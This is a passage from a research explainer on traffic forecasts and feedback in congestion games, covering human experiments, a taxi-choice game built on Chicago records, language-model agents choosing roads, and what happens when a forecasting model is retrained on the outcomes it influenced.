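A group's cost therefore rises the further it is from four drivers, in either direction. If each driver chose at random, with a two-thirds chance of taking route a, the average cost would be 4.67. The results below come from the first two conditions that each group played.

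| Who got information | Average cost, first ten rounds | Average cost, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.60 | 4.56 |
| Half of the group | 4.57 | 4.44 |
| Everyone | 4.72 | 4.34 |

In the first ten rounds, groups in which everyone was informed did worse than groups in which nobody was, and about as badly as random choice. In the last ten rounds, they did better than the uninformed groups. Both differences were statistically significant. Over all 40 rounds, the early losses and later gains roughly cancelled out, and the average costs of 4.51 and 4.58 did not differ significantly.

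Groups in which everyone was informed also became much better at staying in equilibrium. Among groups playing their first condition, the share of consecutive pairs of rounds in which both rounds were exactly at equilibrium rose from 6% early on to 38% in the last ten rounds. When nobody was informed, the share barely changed, from 10% to 11%. The late advantage of informing everyone was clear in the Chinese groups. In the smaller American sample, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

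Noussair and Qiao use simulations to explain why informing everyone can backfire. Informed drivers move towards the route that would have been better last time. This evens out the traffic if few drivers are informed, but creates a new jam if all of them are. For the same reason, information helps each driver less as more drivers have it. In one of their simulations, the only informed driver could save more than 1.5 points per round, while a driver gained nothing from information that three or more others already had.

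The experimental evidence for mass overreaction is weaker than these simulations suggest. Noussair and Qiao's working paper *Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025) reports that the amount of information had only a mild effect on how often groups over- or underreacted to differences in cost. The model that fitted behaviour best assumes that players recall no more than two or three past rounds and choose the route that did better in them. Players in that model may recall different rounds, so they can choose differently even after seeing the same reports.

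Larger groups did not overshoot either in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), which compared people with AI agents. Six groups of 20 people received numerical traffic reports over 40 rounds. Their average imbalance was 0.09, against 0.088 for people choosing by coin toss. The groups did not show the large swings of the two-road example, but the reports also did not help them coordinate better than chance.

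These experiments do not show what happens when people also see a forecast and learn how wrong it was. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their taxi game, but it lasted only 15 rounds. If full feedback takes as long to help there as it did for Noussair and Qiao's groups, the game may have ended before much of the benefit could appear.

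## What happened when full and bandit feedback were compared over repeated rounds?

In the taxi game by Zhang and colleagues, the outcome was closer to the display on average when players had full feedback. But with full feedback the shift stayed about the same over the 15 rounds, while with bandit feedback it fell until the two were roughly equal. The trends were different in two follow-up experiments. No player ever saw the outcome the researchers used to calculate the shift, which is important for interpreting these results.

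### Building a game from taxi records

In *What's a good supply demand model to study visualization equilibria*, a blog post from the planning stage, Jessica Hullman explains why the team chose taxis. The results of Kayongo and colleagues' two-location experiment had been noisy, perhaps because participants got no feedback and perhaps because the task felt contrived. Taxi drivers face a similar choice in real life. Each driver knows a few good places from experience, and a shared display could combine what they all know.

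Taxi records list the passengers drivers found but not the searches that found nobody, so they do not show how many pickups a district would produce if more taxis went there.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the missing searches. They took Chicago taxi trips from 2014 and 2015, chose the three busiest districts, which are neighbours in the city centre, and kept 221 weekday mornings with comparable weather and no special events. For each morning, they listed the taxis that could have been looking for a passenger in one of these districts at 9 am. A taxi that picked someone up in a district must have searched there. If a taxi had no recorded trip at that time, they assumed the driver had gone where he or she had most often found the next passenger from the same starting point over the previous ten days. The estimates used 2.1 million trips by 5,109 drivers.

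They then fitted a curve that relates taxis to pickups in each district. They worked in logarithms, which amounts to this:

pickups = A × (number of taxis)ᵇ

The values of a and b differ between districts. If b is below 1, each extra taxi adds fewer pickups than the one before, so a driver's chance of finding a passenger falls as more taxis enter the district. The researchers could use this curve to score any combination of players' choices, including combinations that never occurred in Chicago.

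The displays were built from the same records. For each of 15 past weekdays, a simulation sent every driver to a district based on that driver's recent habits, and repeated this 1,000 times. Players saw a network diagram in which each district was a circle whose size, colour and label showed the chance of a pickup. The width of the line leading to each circle showed how many taxis were heading there. Some players saw a static diagram of the averages. Others saw an animation that showed the simulated mornings one after another, five per second, to make the uncertainty obvious. Each kind of display was paired with each kind of feedback, making four conditions.

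In each round, players chose one of three districts and guessed how many drivers would go to each. They earned $2 for taking part and 20 cents for every pickup. The median player finished in about 18 minutes. The researchers collected 1,573 valid responses through Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants. Of these, 841 came from the main experiment, 421 from a repeat with the 15 days in a different order, and 311 from a version with more strategic players.

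### How many steps ahead do people think?

The "strategic" part comes from *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004). One of its examples is a contest in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all players reasoned perfectly and expected the same of each other, they would all pick 0. In experiments, the average is usually between 20 and 35.

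Camerer and colleagues explain this by assuming that people stop reasoning after a few steps and each believes everyone else stops earlier. Level-0 players pick at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player thinks everyone else is at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects a mix of the two. If that mix is 40% level 0 and 60% level 1, the expected average is 40 and the best pick is about 27.

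The share of people at each level k follows a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter τ, the average number of steps:

share at level k = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

The formula makes high levels rare, which fits the idea that each further step strains working memory more. Across 24 data sets from the number contest, the median estimate of τ was 1.61, and values between 1 and 2 fitted nearly 100 games of various kinds.

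Zhang and colleagues set τ at 1.5, which puts about 22% of people at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2 and the remaining 20% at higher levels. They dropped the higher levels and rounded the other shares to 30%, 40% and 30%.

In the taxi game, the level-0 drivers are the real ones from the records, who never saw a display. The instructions placed each participant at level 1 or level 2. Level-1 players read that all other drivers would ignore the display and rely on experience. If so, the display should be about right, and the best response is to go where it shows the highest chance of a pickup. Level-2 players read that 40% of the other drivers had no display and 60% had it but each wrongly believed that nobody else did. Level-2 players should therefore expect the district with the highest displayed chance to fill up, and look for a better one.

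Assigning beliefs this way makes each player's choice objectively right or wrong, which would be hard to establish if players could believe anything about each other. The method mostly worked, judging by the comments players left about their strategy. Of the 84 usable comments from level-1 players, four showed a misunderstanding. Of the 83 from level-2 players, 13 described guessing or playing like a level-1 player. The real mix of players was therefore probably a little less strategic than 30-40-30.

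### One morning, three outcomes

Scoring level-2 players requires knowing what level-1 players did, so the level-1 players finished the game first. The level-2 players then played the same days in the same order. As a result, each morning had three different outcomes.

On an invented morning with 300 taxis, the display shows 100 in each district and the best chance of a pickup in West. In this example, 80% of level-1 players go to West, and the rest split evenly between North and East. Of the level-2 players, 59% go to East and the rest go to West. Both percentages are close to those in the main experiment with full feedback.

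| Outcome | Who is in it | West | North | East | Who received it as feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 300 level-0 drivers | 100 | 100 | 100 | level-1 players |
| Level-2 | 120 at level 0, 180 at level 1 | 184 | 58 | 58 | level-2 players |
| System | 90 at level 0, 120 at level 1, 90 at level 2 | 163 | 42 | 95 | nobody |

The system outcome is the relevant one for the shift. The researchers constructed it afterwards by drawing choices from the records and from both groups of players in the 30-40-30 proportions, 500 times for every round.

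With full feedback, a level-1 player therefore saw that the display had been nearly right, because the outcome included only the drivers the display described. A level-2 player saw that West had been far more crowded than the display suggested.

### What feedback changed on average

These are the main experiment's averages over all 15 rounds, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. Given the statistical model, each true value has a 95% probability of lying in its interval.

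| | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 3.9 (2.4 to 6.3) | 5.7 (2.6 to 14.1) |
| Best responses, level 1 | 80% (67% to 92%) | 83% (70% to 93%) |
| Best responses, level 2 | 59% (26% to 90%) | 40% (19% to 85%) |
| Anticipation error, level 2 | 19 (16.9 to 21) | 27.3 (23.8 to 32.2) |

The clearest result is in the last row, where level-2 players who saw full reports guessed the other drivers' choices with about 30% less error than those who got bandit feedback. The intervals do not overlap, and full feedback had the same advantage in both follow-up experiments. Level-1 players had small errors with either kind of feedback, as expected when the display is nearly right.

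The shift was about a third smaller with full feedback than with bandit feedback. The intervals overlap heavily, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. A better test would use an interval for the difference itself, which can be narrower than the two separate intervals suggest. The shift was also smaller with full feedback in the repeat with reordered days and, to a lesser extent, in the version with more strategic players. Much of the uncertainty comes from the animated display with bandit feedback, where the estimated shift was very imprecise. The static display with full feedback had the most consistent results, with a slightly lower shift in all three experiments.

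Animation seems to have made the level-2 task harder. With static displays, 61% of level-2 choices were best responses (interval 25% to 91%), compared with 40% with animated displays (18% to 80%). Kayongo and colleagues had suspected that drawing attention to uncertainty makes it harder to predict how others will react. The taxi results support this only weakly because the intervals are so wide.

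The best-response figures for level 2 also deserve some caution because East was a best response for level-2 players in all 15 rounds. (With static displays, North tied with it in two rounds under bandit feedback and in one under full feedback.) A player who tried East, did well and stayed there would have had a perfect record without predicting anything. The anticipation error is a stricter test because it requires a number for each district, although a player with full feedback could do fairly well by copying the previous round's picture. In both cases, players were learning about an error that hardly changed, because the display kept showing too small a crowd in West. If it had been too low one morning and too high the next, sticking with East would have been much less useful.

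When the researchers scored the same choices against the system outcome, full feedback brought individual players only small benefits. Level-2 players found a passenger 3.4 percentage points more often with full feedback than with bandit feedback, and level-1 players 1.7 points more often, but the ranges for both differences include zero. The gap between levels was larger. Level-2 players clearly found more passengers than level-1 players, most of whom were competing with each other in West.

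### How many passengers did the drivers find together?

The welfare ratio is the number of pickups divided by the most pickups that any split of the drivers could have achieved. In both the main experiment and the repeat with reordered days, the estimated ratio was between 83% and 89% in every condition.

The paper also gives averages of 90% for bandit feedback (86% to 94%) and 87% for full feedback (82% to 91%), without stating which experiment they describe. They cannot both come from the 30-40-30 experiments, where no condition exceeded 89%. They most likely come from the version with more strategic players, because they directly follow a sentence about that version and welfare was higher in it. The averages differ by three points, and their intervals overlap.

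Over the rounds of the main experiment, welfare rose slightly with bandit feedback and fell slightly with full feedback. Reordering the days weakened both trends. With more strategic players, welfare rose in every condition except the static display with full feedback.

Fewer drivers find passengers when they learn to avoid a crowded district. Zhang and colleagues suggest that level-2 players crowd into East and overlook North, which is not the best choice at either level. On the pickup curve, an extra taxi adds b times the district's average pickup chance to total pickups, so a move can help the driver and still reduce the total. Suppose that West offers a 40% chance with b at 0.8, and East a 50% chance with b at 0.4. A driver who moves from West to East raises their own chance by 10 percentage points. But West loses 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 pickups, and East gains only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, because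 most of the newcomer's passengers would have found another taxi. These values of b are invented, and with the same b in both districts, the move would have raised the total.

### Round by round

The three experiments disagree about whether the shift falls with repetition.

| Experiment | Bandit feedback | Full feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Main (30-40-30) | fell | about level |
| Days in a different order (30-40-30) | roughly flat | roughly flat |
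| More level-2 players (15-35-50) | rose | rose with the animated display, but not with the static one |

In the main experiment, the four conditions started far apart and had converged by round 15. The overall averages of 3.9 and 5.7 therefore don't show that the gap was wide early on and nearly gone by the end. Someone who looked only at the last round would conclude that feedback made little difference to the shift.

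The early gap is a little strange. Before the first paid round, players had seen only one example of a feedback page, in a practice trial, and the displays were the same for both feedback groups, so a gap at that point cannot come from long experience. Level-2 players might plausibly have learned a lot from one or two full reports, since a single report shows how badly the display underestimated West. The groups may also have differed by chance. The statistical model could contribute too, because it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the shift. If full feedback produced a sharp drop over the first few rounds and no further drop afterwards, a straight line would spread that drop over the whole game.

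The repeat with reordered days used the same 15 mornings and the same mix of levels. If practice alone had caused the fall under bandit feedback, the fall should have appeared there too. It did not, which suggests that some of the fall came from which mornings were late in the sequence. But the repeat had only half as many participants per condition, so it was less likely to detect a trend. Giving each player a different order would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the order of days, but the staged design does not allow this, because level-2 players need opponents who reached the same morning with the same amount of experience.

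For the version with more level-2 players, the researchers raised τ to 3. At that value, the formula puts about 58% of people at level 3 or above. The game included none of them, so its mix of 15% level-0, 35% level-1 and 50% level-2 players describes fewer than half of the people in the original distribution. The instructions for level-2 players also gave the split between level-0 and level-1 drivers as 20 to 80, but in the simulated population it was 15 to 35, or 30 to 70. The experiment is better read as a test of what happens with more level-2 players than as a picture of a very sophisticated population.

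Those level-2 players chose the best district more often than in the main experiment, but they guessed the exact numbers less accurately. Zhang and colleagues attribute the better choices to the larger share of level-1 drivers among the drivers they faced, which makes the crowd in West easier to predict. Yet the shift rose over the rounds in three of the four conditions.

### Does learning by level-2 players explain the pattern?

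In Zhang and colleagues' explanation, level-1 players flock to West, which pushes the outcome away from the display. Some level-2 players also choose West at first because it looks best on the screen. When full feedback shows these level-2 players that West is overcrowded, they move to East, which brings the outcome closer to the display again.

An exploratory analysis of the separate districts supports part of this. In all three experiments, more drivers went to West than the display showed, and fewer went to North and East. With full feedback, relatively more chose East and fewer chose West.

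The morning with 300 taxis shows roughly how large the effect could be. For simplicity, we can measure the shift as the number of taxis that would have to change districts to match the display.

| Level-2 players who choose East | West | North | East | Taxis out of place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, as with bandit feedback | 180 | 42 | 78 | 80 |
| 59%, as with full feedback | 163 | 42 | 95 | 63 |
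| 100% | 126 | 42 | 132 | 58 |

Under this explanation, going from 40% to 59% would reduce the shift by about a fifth. The measured reduction was about a third, so the explanation accounts for the direction of the change and much of its size.

The trends over rounds count against the idea that level-2 players' moves shrink the shift. Level-2 players with full feedback kept getting better at choosing East as the game went on, so the shift should have fallen from round to round, but in the main experiment it did not. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes the shift as decreasing with repeated decisions and infers that people would come to trust and rely on the display more, although the experiment measured neither trust nor reliance.

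A floor on the shift does not save the explanation, because East generally stayed below the displayed number of taxis in the actual game, so the shift could still have fallen. In the table, the shift stops falling once 64% of level-2 players choose East, which brings East to the 100 taxis on the display. After that, each driver who leaves West only adds to an excess in East, and North remains 58 taxis short.

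Level-1 players may have offset some of the gain, because they also got slightly better at their task over the rounds, which for them means choosing West more reliably. In the example, a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of level-1 players who choose West puts 12 more taxis out of place, while the same rise in the share of level-2 players who choose East reduces the number out of place by 9. The effect is larger for level-1 players because there are more of them. But their improvement was small and happened under both kinds of feedback, so it cannot explain why the line stayed level under one and fell under the other.

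The explanation fits the bandit groups better. A level-2 player who sees only pickups can still learn by trial and error that East is the better choice, but it takes longer. That would produce a high shift at first and a gradual fall, as in the main experiment. In the repeat with reordered days, level-2 players who had bandit feedback and the animated display may have stopped learning, and there the shift did not fall. This fits the idea that level-2 players who leave West bring the outcome closer to the display. It also suggests that full feedback mostly made the benefit arrive earlier. The explanation does not account for the rise in the version with more level-2 players, where the shift grew even though more players had learned to choose the right district.

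### What the players could not learn

The game is seriously limited as a test of whether repetition reduces the shift, because players' feedback was based on the beliefs they were assigned. In the example, 163 taxis end up in West, but level-1 players get a report of 100, and their chance of a pickup is calculated from that number. They could go to West 15 times without the actual crowd ever lowering their chances. Real drivers would notice that they were getting too few pickups in West and try somewhere else. That would probably reduce the shift, but 40% of the drivers in the game had no reason to switch.

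The report shown to level-2 players similarly left out their own choices. It counted only level-0 and level-1 drivers, so it would show 58 taxis in East even if all 90 level-2 players went there and the district had 132. The game therefore could not produce the kind of overshoot in which everyone reads the same report, goes to the emptier option and finds it full. A low shift under full feedback is less reassuring because the design removed one of the main ways full feedback could make things worse.

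The instructions also kept beliefs fixed by repeating them on every decision screen. Outside such a game, people's reasoning changes with experience. Camerer and colleagues note that when the same group plays the number contest several times, its average guess moves close to 0. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell how players would have behaved with feedback from the whole population, and suggest running the game with everyone online at once.

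The researchers never retrained the model, so its forecasts were still for drivers without a display. The game is therefore a poor guide to a service that updates its forecasts.

The trends are also based on fewer data points than the 1,573 responses, because the analysis of the shift uses one average per round and condition, or 60 per experiment. Each condition had a single pool of players, and drawing from that pool 500 times does not create groups with independent histories. By comparison, Noussair and Qiao had 48 separate groups.

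The taxi game lasted only 15 rounds, and the bandit line was still falling when it met the full-feedback line in round 15. With more rounds, it might have levelled off there or continued below it. In Noussair and Qiao's *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, the advantage of informing everyone was clear only towards the end of 40 rounds. Selten and colleagues chose 200 rounds for their route-choice experiment, partly because of a 2001 study by Berninghaus and Erhart. That study used a game in which everyone's pay depends on the least effort that anyone in the group makes. Groups tend towards the worst equilibrium in short versions of such games, but over 100 rounds they moved to the best one. Even with more rounds, the taxi game's outcome might not have become steady. Selten and colleagues' commuters, whose feedback came from their actual group, were still switching roads after 200 rounds.

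## Does the answer change when AI agents act on the forecast?

In the experiments so far, people reacted to the same report in different ways, which kept the crowd from shifting too far in one direction. But if thousands of drivers let AI agents running on the same language model choose their routes, the agents may all respond to a forecast in the same way. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, by Takahiro Ezaki, Naoto Imura and Katsuhiro Nishinari, tests this with groups of agents, groups of people and mixed groups.

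### Four messages to fifty drivers

Fifty agents commute every day on two identical roads. If n of the N agents take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. Both roads take 60 minutes when traffic splits evenly, and a road that everyone uses takes 100 minutes.

Each agent is a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with extended reasoning switched off. The prompt gives the rules, the agent's own roads and travel times over the past five days, and a traffic broadcast. It also asks the agent to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. There were four versions of the broadcast:

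- no report
- yesterday's travel times on both roads
- a tip naming the road that was less crowded yesterday
- the same tip with a warning that many drivers will probably see it and switch, so that road may become congested

Ezaki and colleagues ran each version ten times for 60 days. The table gives medians from day 6 onwards. Imbalance is the average distance between a road's share of the traffic and one half, so it is 0 for an even split and 0.5 if everyone takes the same road. Switching is the share of agents who change roads from one day to the next.

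| Broadcast | Travel time | Imbalance | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | 0.48 | 99% |
| Yesterday's times | 71 min | 0.23 | 66% |
| Tip | 64 min | 0.13 | 71% |
| Tip and warning | 95 min | 0.47 | 7% |

Agents who chose by coin toss would have averaged 60.8 minutes, less than under any of the four broadcasts.

The first two rows compare bandit feedback, where agents knew only their own travel times, with a report on both roads. In one run without the report, 29 agents took the slower road on day 2 and 21 took the other. All 29 then switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, so the next split was 2 to 48. From then on, nearly everyone changed roads every morning. Reporting both travel times saved 25 minutes, a far larger effect than Selten and colleagues found among people.

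A simple learning program that keeps an estimate of each road's travel time, and usually picks the faster road, reacted the opposite way. When Ezaki and colleagues gave it both roads' times, its imbalance rose from 0.06 to 0.44. More feedback can therefore stabilise one population and destabilise another in the same game.

### Why the warning defeated itself

With the warning, about 96% of the agents used the same road. Each morning the tip named the nearly empty road and the warning predicted a rush towards it, but almost all the agents stayed where they were, so the next morning's broadcast named the same road again. The warning was therefore wrong every day, although the tip was right. The shift can't be calculated because the warning included no figure, but the road it described as likely to fill up carried about 4% of the traffic.

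With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. Any agent on it could cut the trip to 26.4 minutes by switching alone. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to day 100, and the crowding persisted in every one.

Part of the reason is the usual problem with bandit feedback. Agents who stay on one road see five slow trips and learn nothing about the other. But even trying the empty road did not help much. In groups of 20 agents, the few who took it and had a fast trip almost always returned to the crowded road the next day. After a slow trip, agents switched only 3% of the time.

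The agents reacted to the warning as strongly at the end of the game as at the beginning, unlike the drivers in the earlier example of a constant forecast, who gradually stopped reacting to an app that was always wrong. The model did not change during the game, so past days could influence a choice only through the prompt, which included the warning again every morning. Giving agents their full history instead of five days left the average at 97 minutes.

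Changing the message ended the pattern immediately. When the previous day's travel times replaced the tip and warning on day 31, at least 96% of agents chose the empty road and congested it. The swings then shrank, and travel times averaged between 67 and 74 minutes from day 36 to day 50. In the reverse experiment, no agent took the recommended road on the first day of the warning. The current message evidently mattered more than the history, but this test replaced the whole broadcast, so it does not isolate the effect of the warning sentence.

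Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when no agents were warned, 65 when five were and 95 when all were. Agents who weren't warned received yesterday's times. About 70% of agents who saw the times chose the road that was emptier yesterday, compared with 4% of those who got the warning. If 30% of agents get the warning, the expected share on that road is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%, or about 50%. Actual traffic was less even than this calculation implies because the shares varied from day to day.

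### Where the extra minutes come from

Let f be the share of agents who choose the road that was less crowded the day before. The average travel time is then:

60 + 160 × [(average f − ½)² + variance of f]

The first term in the brackets measures a steady lean towards or away from that road. The second measures how much the response varies from day to day. In one run with the warning, f averaged 0.032 and its variance was 0.0007. The lean added 160 × 0.468² = 35.0 minutes to the average trip and the variation added 0.1, bringing it to 95.2 minutes, allowing for rounding.

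| Broadcast | Average f | Cost of the lean | Cost of the variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 34 min | 0.1 min |
| Yesterday's times | 0.69 | 6 min | 5 min |
| Tip | 0.54 | 0.4 min | 4 min |
| Tip and warning | 0.04 | 34 min | 0.2 min |

Agents did equally badly with no report and with the warning. Without a report, nearly all of them took the road that had been emptier, so the jam moved each day. With the warning, nearly all of them avoided that road, so the jam stayed where it was. The bare tip removed almost all of the lean toward one road, and most of the remaining loss came from daily variation.

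### People who read the same warning

The human experiment had 12 groups of 20 people. Six, mentioned earlier, saw yesterday's times and split about as evenly as coin tosses would. The other six saw the tip and warning and split just as evenly, and the average trip took about 62 minutes in both sets. In GPT groups of the same size, the average trip took 73 minutes with the times and 96 with the warning.

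Of the 119 people in those groups who answered a questionnaire, 96 said the warning had influenced them moderately or strongly. But 38 said they usually took the road that looked faster, while 47 said they usually took the other one because they expected people to switch. These opposite responses partly cancelled each other out, as did those of Selten and colleagues' direct and contrary responders.

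The choices support this account. How often people took the recommended road varied about three times as much as it would by chance, and those who favoured it early tended to favour it later too. Among 100 agents, 98 took it less than 10% of the time.

The agents' prompt asked them to consider other drivers' reactions, while the human instructions did not, which may have widened the contrast. People also earned a bonus for short trips. The results may therefore reflect differences in set-up as well as in the kind of driver.

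### Who bears the cost in a mixed group

Ezaki and colleagues then put people and agents on the same roads. They ran 24 groups of 20 with 5, 10 or 15 agents, and everyone received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI-controlled but not how many.

| Agents in the group | Imbalance | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 61 min | 61 min | 61 min |
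| 10 | 0.09 | 57 min | 67 min | 62 min |
| 15 | 0.26 | 44 min | 80 min | 71 min |

People increasingly took the recommended road, which the agents almost never used. In the groups with 15 agents, the share of people on it rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten. The warning had predicted this behaviour, but there were too few people to congest the road. Repetition helped here because the agents' behaviour was steady enough for people to learn from.

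Five people can only partly relieve the congestion caused by 15 agents. If all the agents take one road and all the people take the other, the agents need 80 minutes and the people 40, which is close to what happened. The group averaged 71 minutes, compared with 96 for an all-agent group, but the agents' trips took 37 minutes longer than the people's. An agent could have cut its own trip to 44 minutes by joining the five people. If real assistants behaved this way, customers who let them choose the route would spend longer in traffic than people who chose for themselves.

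People seem to have learned this from their travel times, without working out what share of the players were AI. On average, they switched roads 73% of the time after a slow trip and 22% after a fast one. Their estimates of that share averaged 63%, 67% and 69% when the true shares were 25%, 50% and 75%.

In all eight sets of groups, imbalance was higher with 15 agents than with 5. The main statistical test gives p = 0.004, but it assumes that the eight sets are independent, and some of them shared recruitment sessions. When the researchers treated the linked sets as single units, too few units remained for any result to be significant at the 5% level. The size of the gap is more persuasive than the test, because every group with 15 agents was more unbalanced than every group with fewer.

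### Other models, other wording

Here are average travel times with other models and settings, over five runs each:

| Model | Tip | Tip and warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 min | 94 min |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 min | 70 min |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 min | 75 min |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 min | 78 min |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92 min | 90 min |
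| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 min | 88 min |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 min | 83 min |

The warning made agents avoid the recommended road more in every row except GPT-6 Luna with medium reasoning. Complete lock-in was less widespread. Ezaki and colleagues called a run frozen if imbalance was at least 0.25, no more than 20% of agents switched per day and the same road stayed busier for at least ten days in a row. By this definition, no Claude or Gemini run froze, although three Claude runs only slightly exceeded the switching limit.

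Reasoning stopped GPT-5.4 mini from freezing, but it had the opposite effect in the newer GPT-6 Luna. At medium reasoning, Luna's default setting, all ten runs froze, including the five with no warning. In a sample of the agents' explanations from one of those five runs, 88% mentioned crowding or other drivers switching, although the tip had mentioned neither. These explanations may not reveal why the agents chose as they did, but they are consistent with agents anticipating a rush without being warned.

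Small changes in wording also mattered. A more forceful warning sent nearly every agent down one road, while one of two milder rephrasings reduced the average trip to 83 minutes and prevented the freeze. Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning cut the average from 95 minutes to 86, but two of five runs still froze. Adding them to the bare tip raised the average from 64 minutes to 80, because too many agents chose the emptier road.

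The format of the information can also affect whether agents align. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, had agents move around a circle after reading where the others were. Whenever the rules encouraged alignment, all the GPT groups that read numerical summaries aligned, and none that read histograms did. Claude showed the reverse pattern when the encouragement was stronger.

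### When repetition helps

Other language-model commuters do improve with repetition. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 agents all chose the same route on the first day. Some then switched, but inertia kept them from all moving at once, and traffic settled at equilibrium within the 20-day simulation.

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) found that agents' progress over repeated rounds depends on how the prompt describes earlier ones. They had 18 GPT-4o agents choose between two equally good routes for 40 rounds. When agents read a compact summary of earlier rounds, traffic moved closer to an even split over time. When they read the full transcript, traffic showed no clear trend, and agents often reacted only to the latest round. Agents who saw everyone's choices switched routes more than those who saw only their own.

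Goodyear and colleagues also tested something close to the difference between bandit and full feedback. They told some agents what they had earned, and others how much more they would have earned on the best route. This made no consistent difference with two routes, where agents had to spread out. Learning what they had missed helped more when the researchers added a third route that was never worse than the others, so every agent could take it. Among agents who read summaries including everyone's choices, it raised the average number on that route from 10.9 to 17.4 out of 18.

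Learning can also be slow. *Comparing AI and human decision-making mechanisms in daily collaborative experiments* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o over 40 simulated days of commuting. Travel costs fell over time in all three groups, but the models' costs stayed higher than people's. GPT-4o agents changed routes 1.24 times a day, compared with 0.78 for people, and their choices never stabilized. These models are old, but GPT-6 Luna's results show that newer ones do not necessarily do better.

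### Making identical agents choose differently

Even without a forecast, copies of one model often give the same answer when they are rewarded for giving different ones. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to name something, such as a city, and rewarded them for differing from another player of the same kind. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for two people. The need for an obscure answer often appeared in the models' written reasoning. Pairing different models or making their output more random reduced the matches, but people still matched less often.

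Shared information can cause this problem and still be too useful to withhold. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 16 agents send jobs to two servers, one that could process six jobs per round and one that could process two. When GPT-6 Luna agents saw how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose the larger server, the ten it rejected all tried the smaller one, and the remaining eight all went back to the larger one. The agents finished sooner without the counts. In another test, the larger server recovered from a failure, but an outdated report still listed it as down. The counts showed that it had recovered, and Claude Haiku 5.5 agents missed 20% of their deadlines with the counts and 74% without them.

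Once the Haiku agents learned of a successful request, all nine that still had jobs chose the recovered server. It could process only six, and the other server sat unused, though it could have processed two. The researchers then gave agents numbers without instructions for using them. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents spread out and completed more jobs when each agent in a group had a different number than when all had the same one. Every agent still had the same correct evidence about the servers.

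*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that mixing different models increased overload, meaning demand above supply, when a resource was scarce and reduced it when the resource was plentiful. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) let three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to draw on a limited supply, after seeing how many had done so in recent rounds. Overload occurred in 54% of rounds with smaller models and 73% with larger ones. Deciding by weighted coin toss would have lowered this to between 26% and 31% in the set-ups for which the paper gives figures. However, the coin tosses were weighted to limit overload, while the agents pursued their own payoffs, and the comparison between model sizes was not fully controlled.

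The environment can also lead agents that chose alike to make different choices. In the simulated freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), agents agreed extremely closely on the first day, but whether they kept agreeing depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded. In Ezaki and colleagues' two-road setting, the only such response was a longer trip, which the agents given the warning mostly accepted.

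## What happens when the model is retrained on outcomes it influenced?

A company running a real traffic app would keep updating its model, unlike the researchers in the taxi game. If the app forecast that 70% of drivers would take road A and only 34% did, the company would retrain the model on recent traffic, which is partly a reaction to the app's forecasts.

### Copying each outcome into the next display

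In the simplest form of retraining, the app shows each day's outcome as the next day's prediction. If it shows 70% for road A and 34% of drivers take it, the app shows 34% the next morning. Road A then looks less busy, so more drivers take it. The table continues the example with s at 50%, for a response coefficient of −0.8 and a stronger one of −1.2.

| Round | Display (r = −0.8) | Outcome | Shift | Display (r = −1.2) | Outcome | Shift |
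|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 34% | 36 | 70% | 26% | 44 |
| 2 | 34% | 62.8% | 28.8 | 26% | 78.8% | 52.8 |
| 3 | 62.8% | 39.8% | 23.0 | 78.8% | 15.4% | 63.4 |
| 4 | 39.8% | 58.2% | 18.4 | 15.4% | 91.5% | 76.0 |

The forecast overshoots in both cases, but the errors shrink in the first and grow in the second. The original equation explains why. It puts the outcome at a distance of r(display − s) from s, and the outcome is now the next display, so:

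next display − s = r(display − s)

Each retraining multiplies the distance from s by |r|, so after n retrainings the distance is |r|ⁿ times its starting value. It shrinks towards zero only if |r| < 1. The size of the shift is always |1 − r| times that distance, so it shrinks or grows at the same rate.

If r is 0, a single retraining removes all the error, which is why retraining works well against ordinary mistakes. If r is −0.8, the shift takes 17 retrainings to fall below one point. At −1, the app alternates between 70% and 30% forever. At −1.2, the errors grow until they reach the limits of the scale, and from the seventh round the app alternates between 100% and 0% and is completely wrong every day.

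Retraining behaves differently when r is positive. With r = +0.8, the display falls from 70% to 66% and then 62.8%, and the shift falls from 4 points to 3.2 and then 2.6. With r = +1.2, the display rises until it reaches 100%. Everyone then takes road A, so the forecast is self-consistent, although it differs from the self-consistent forecast at 50%.

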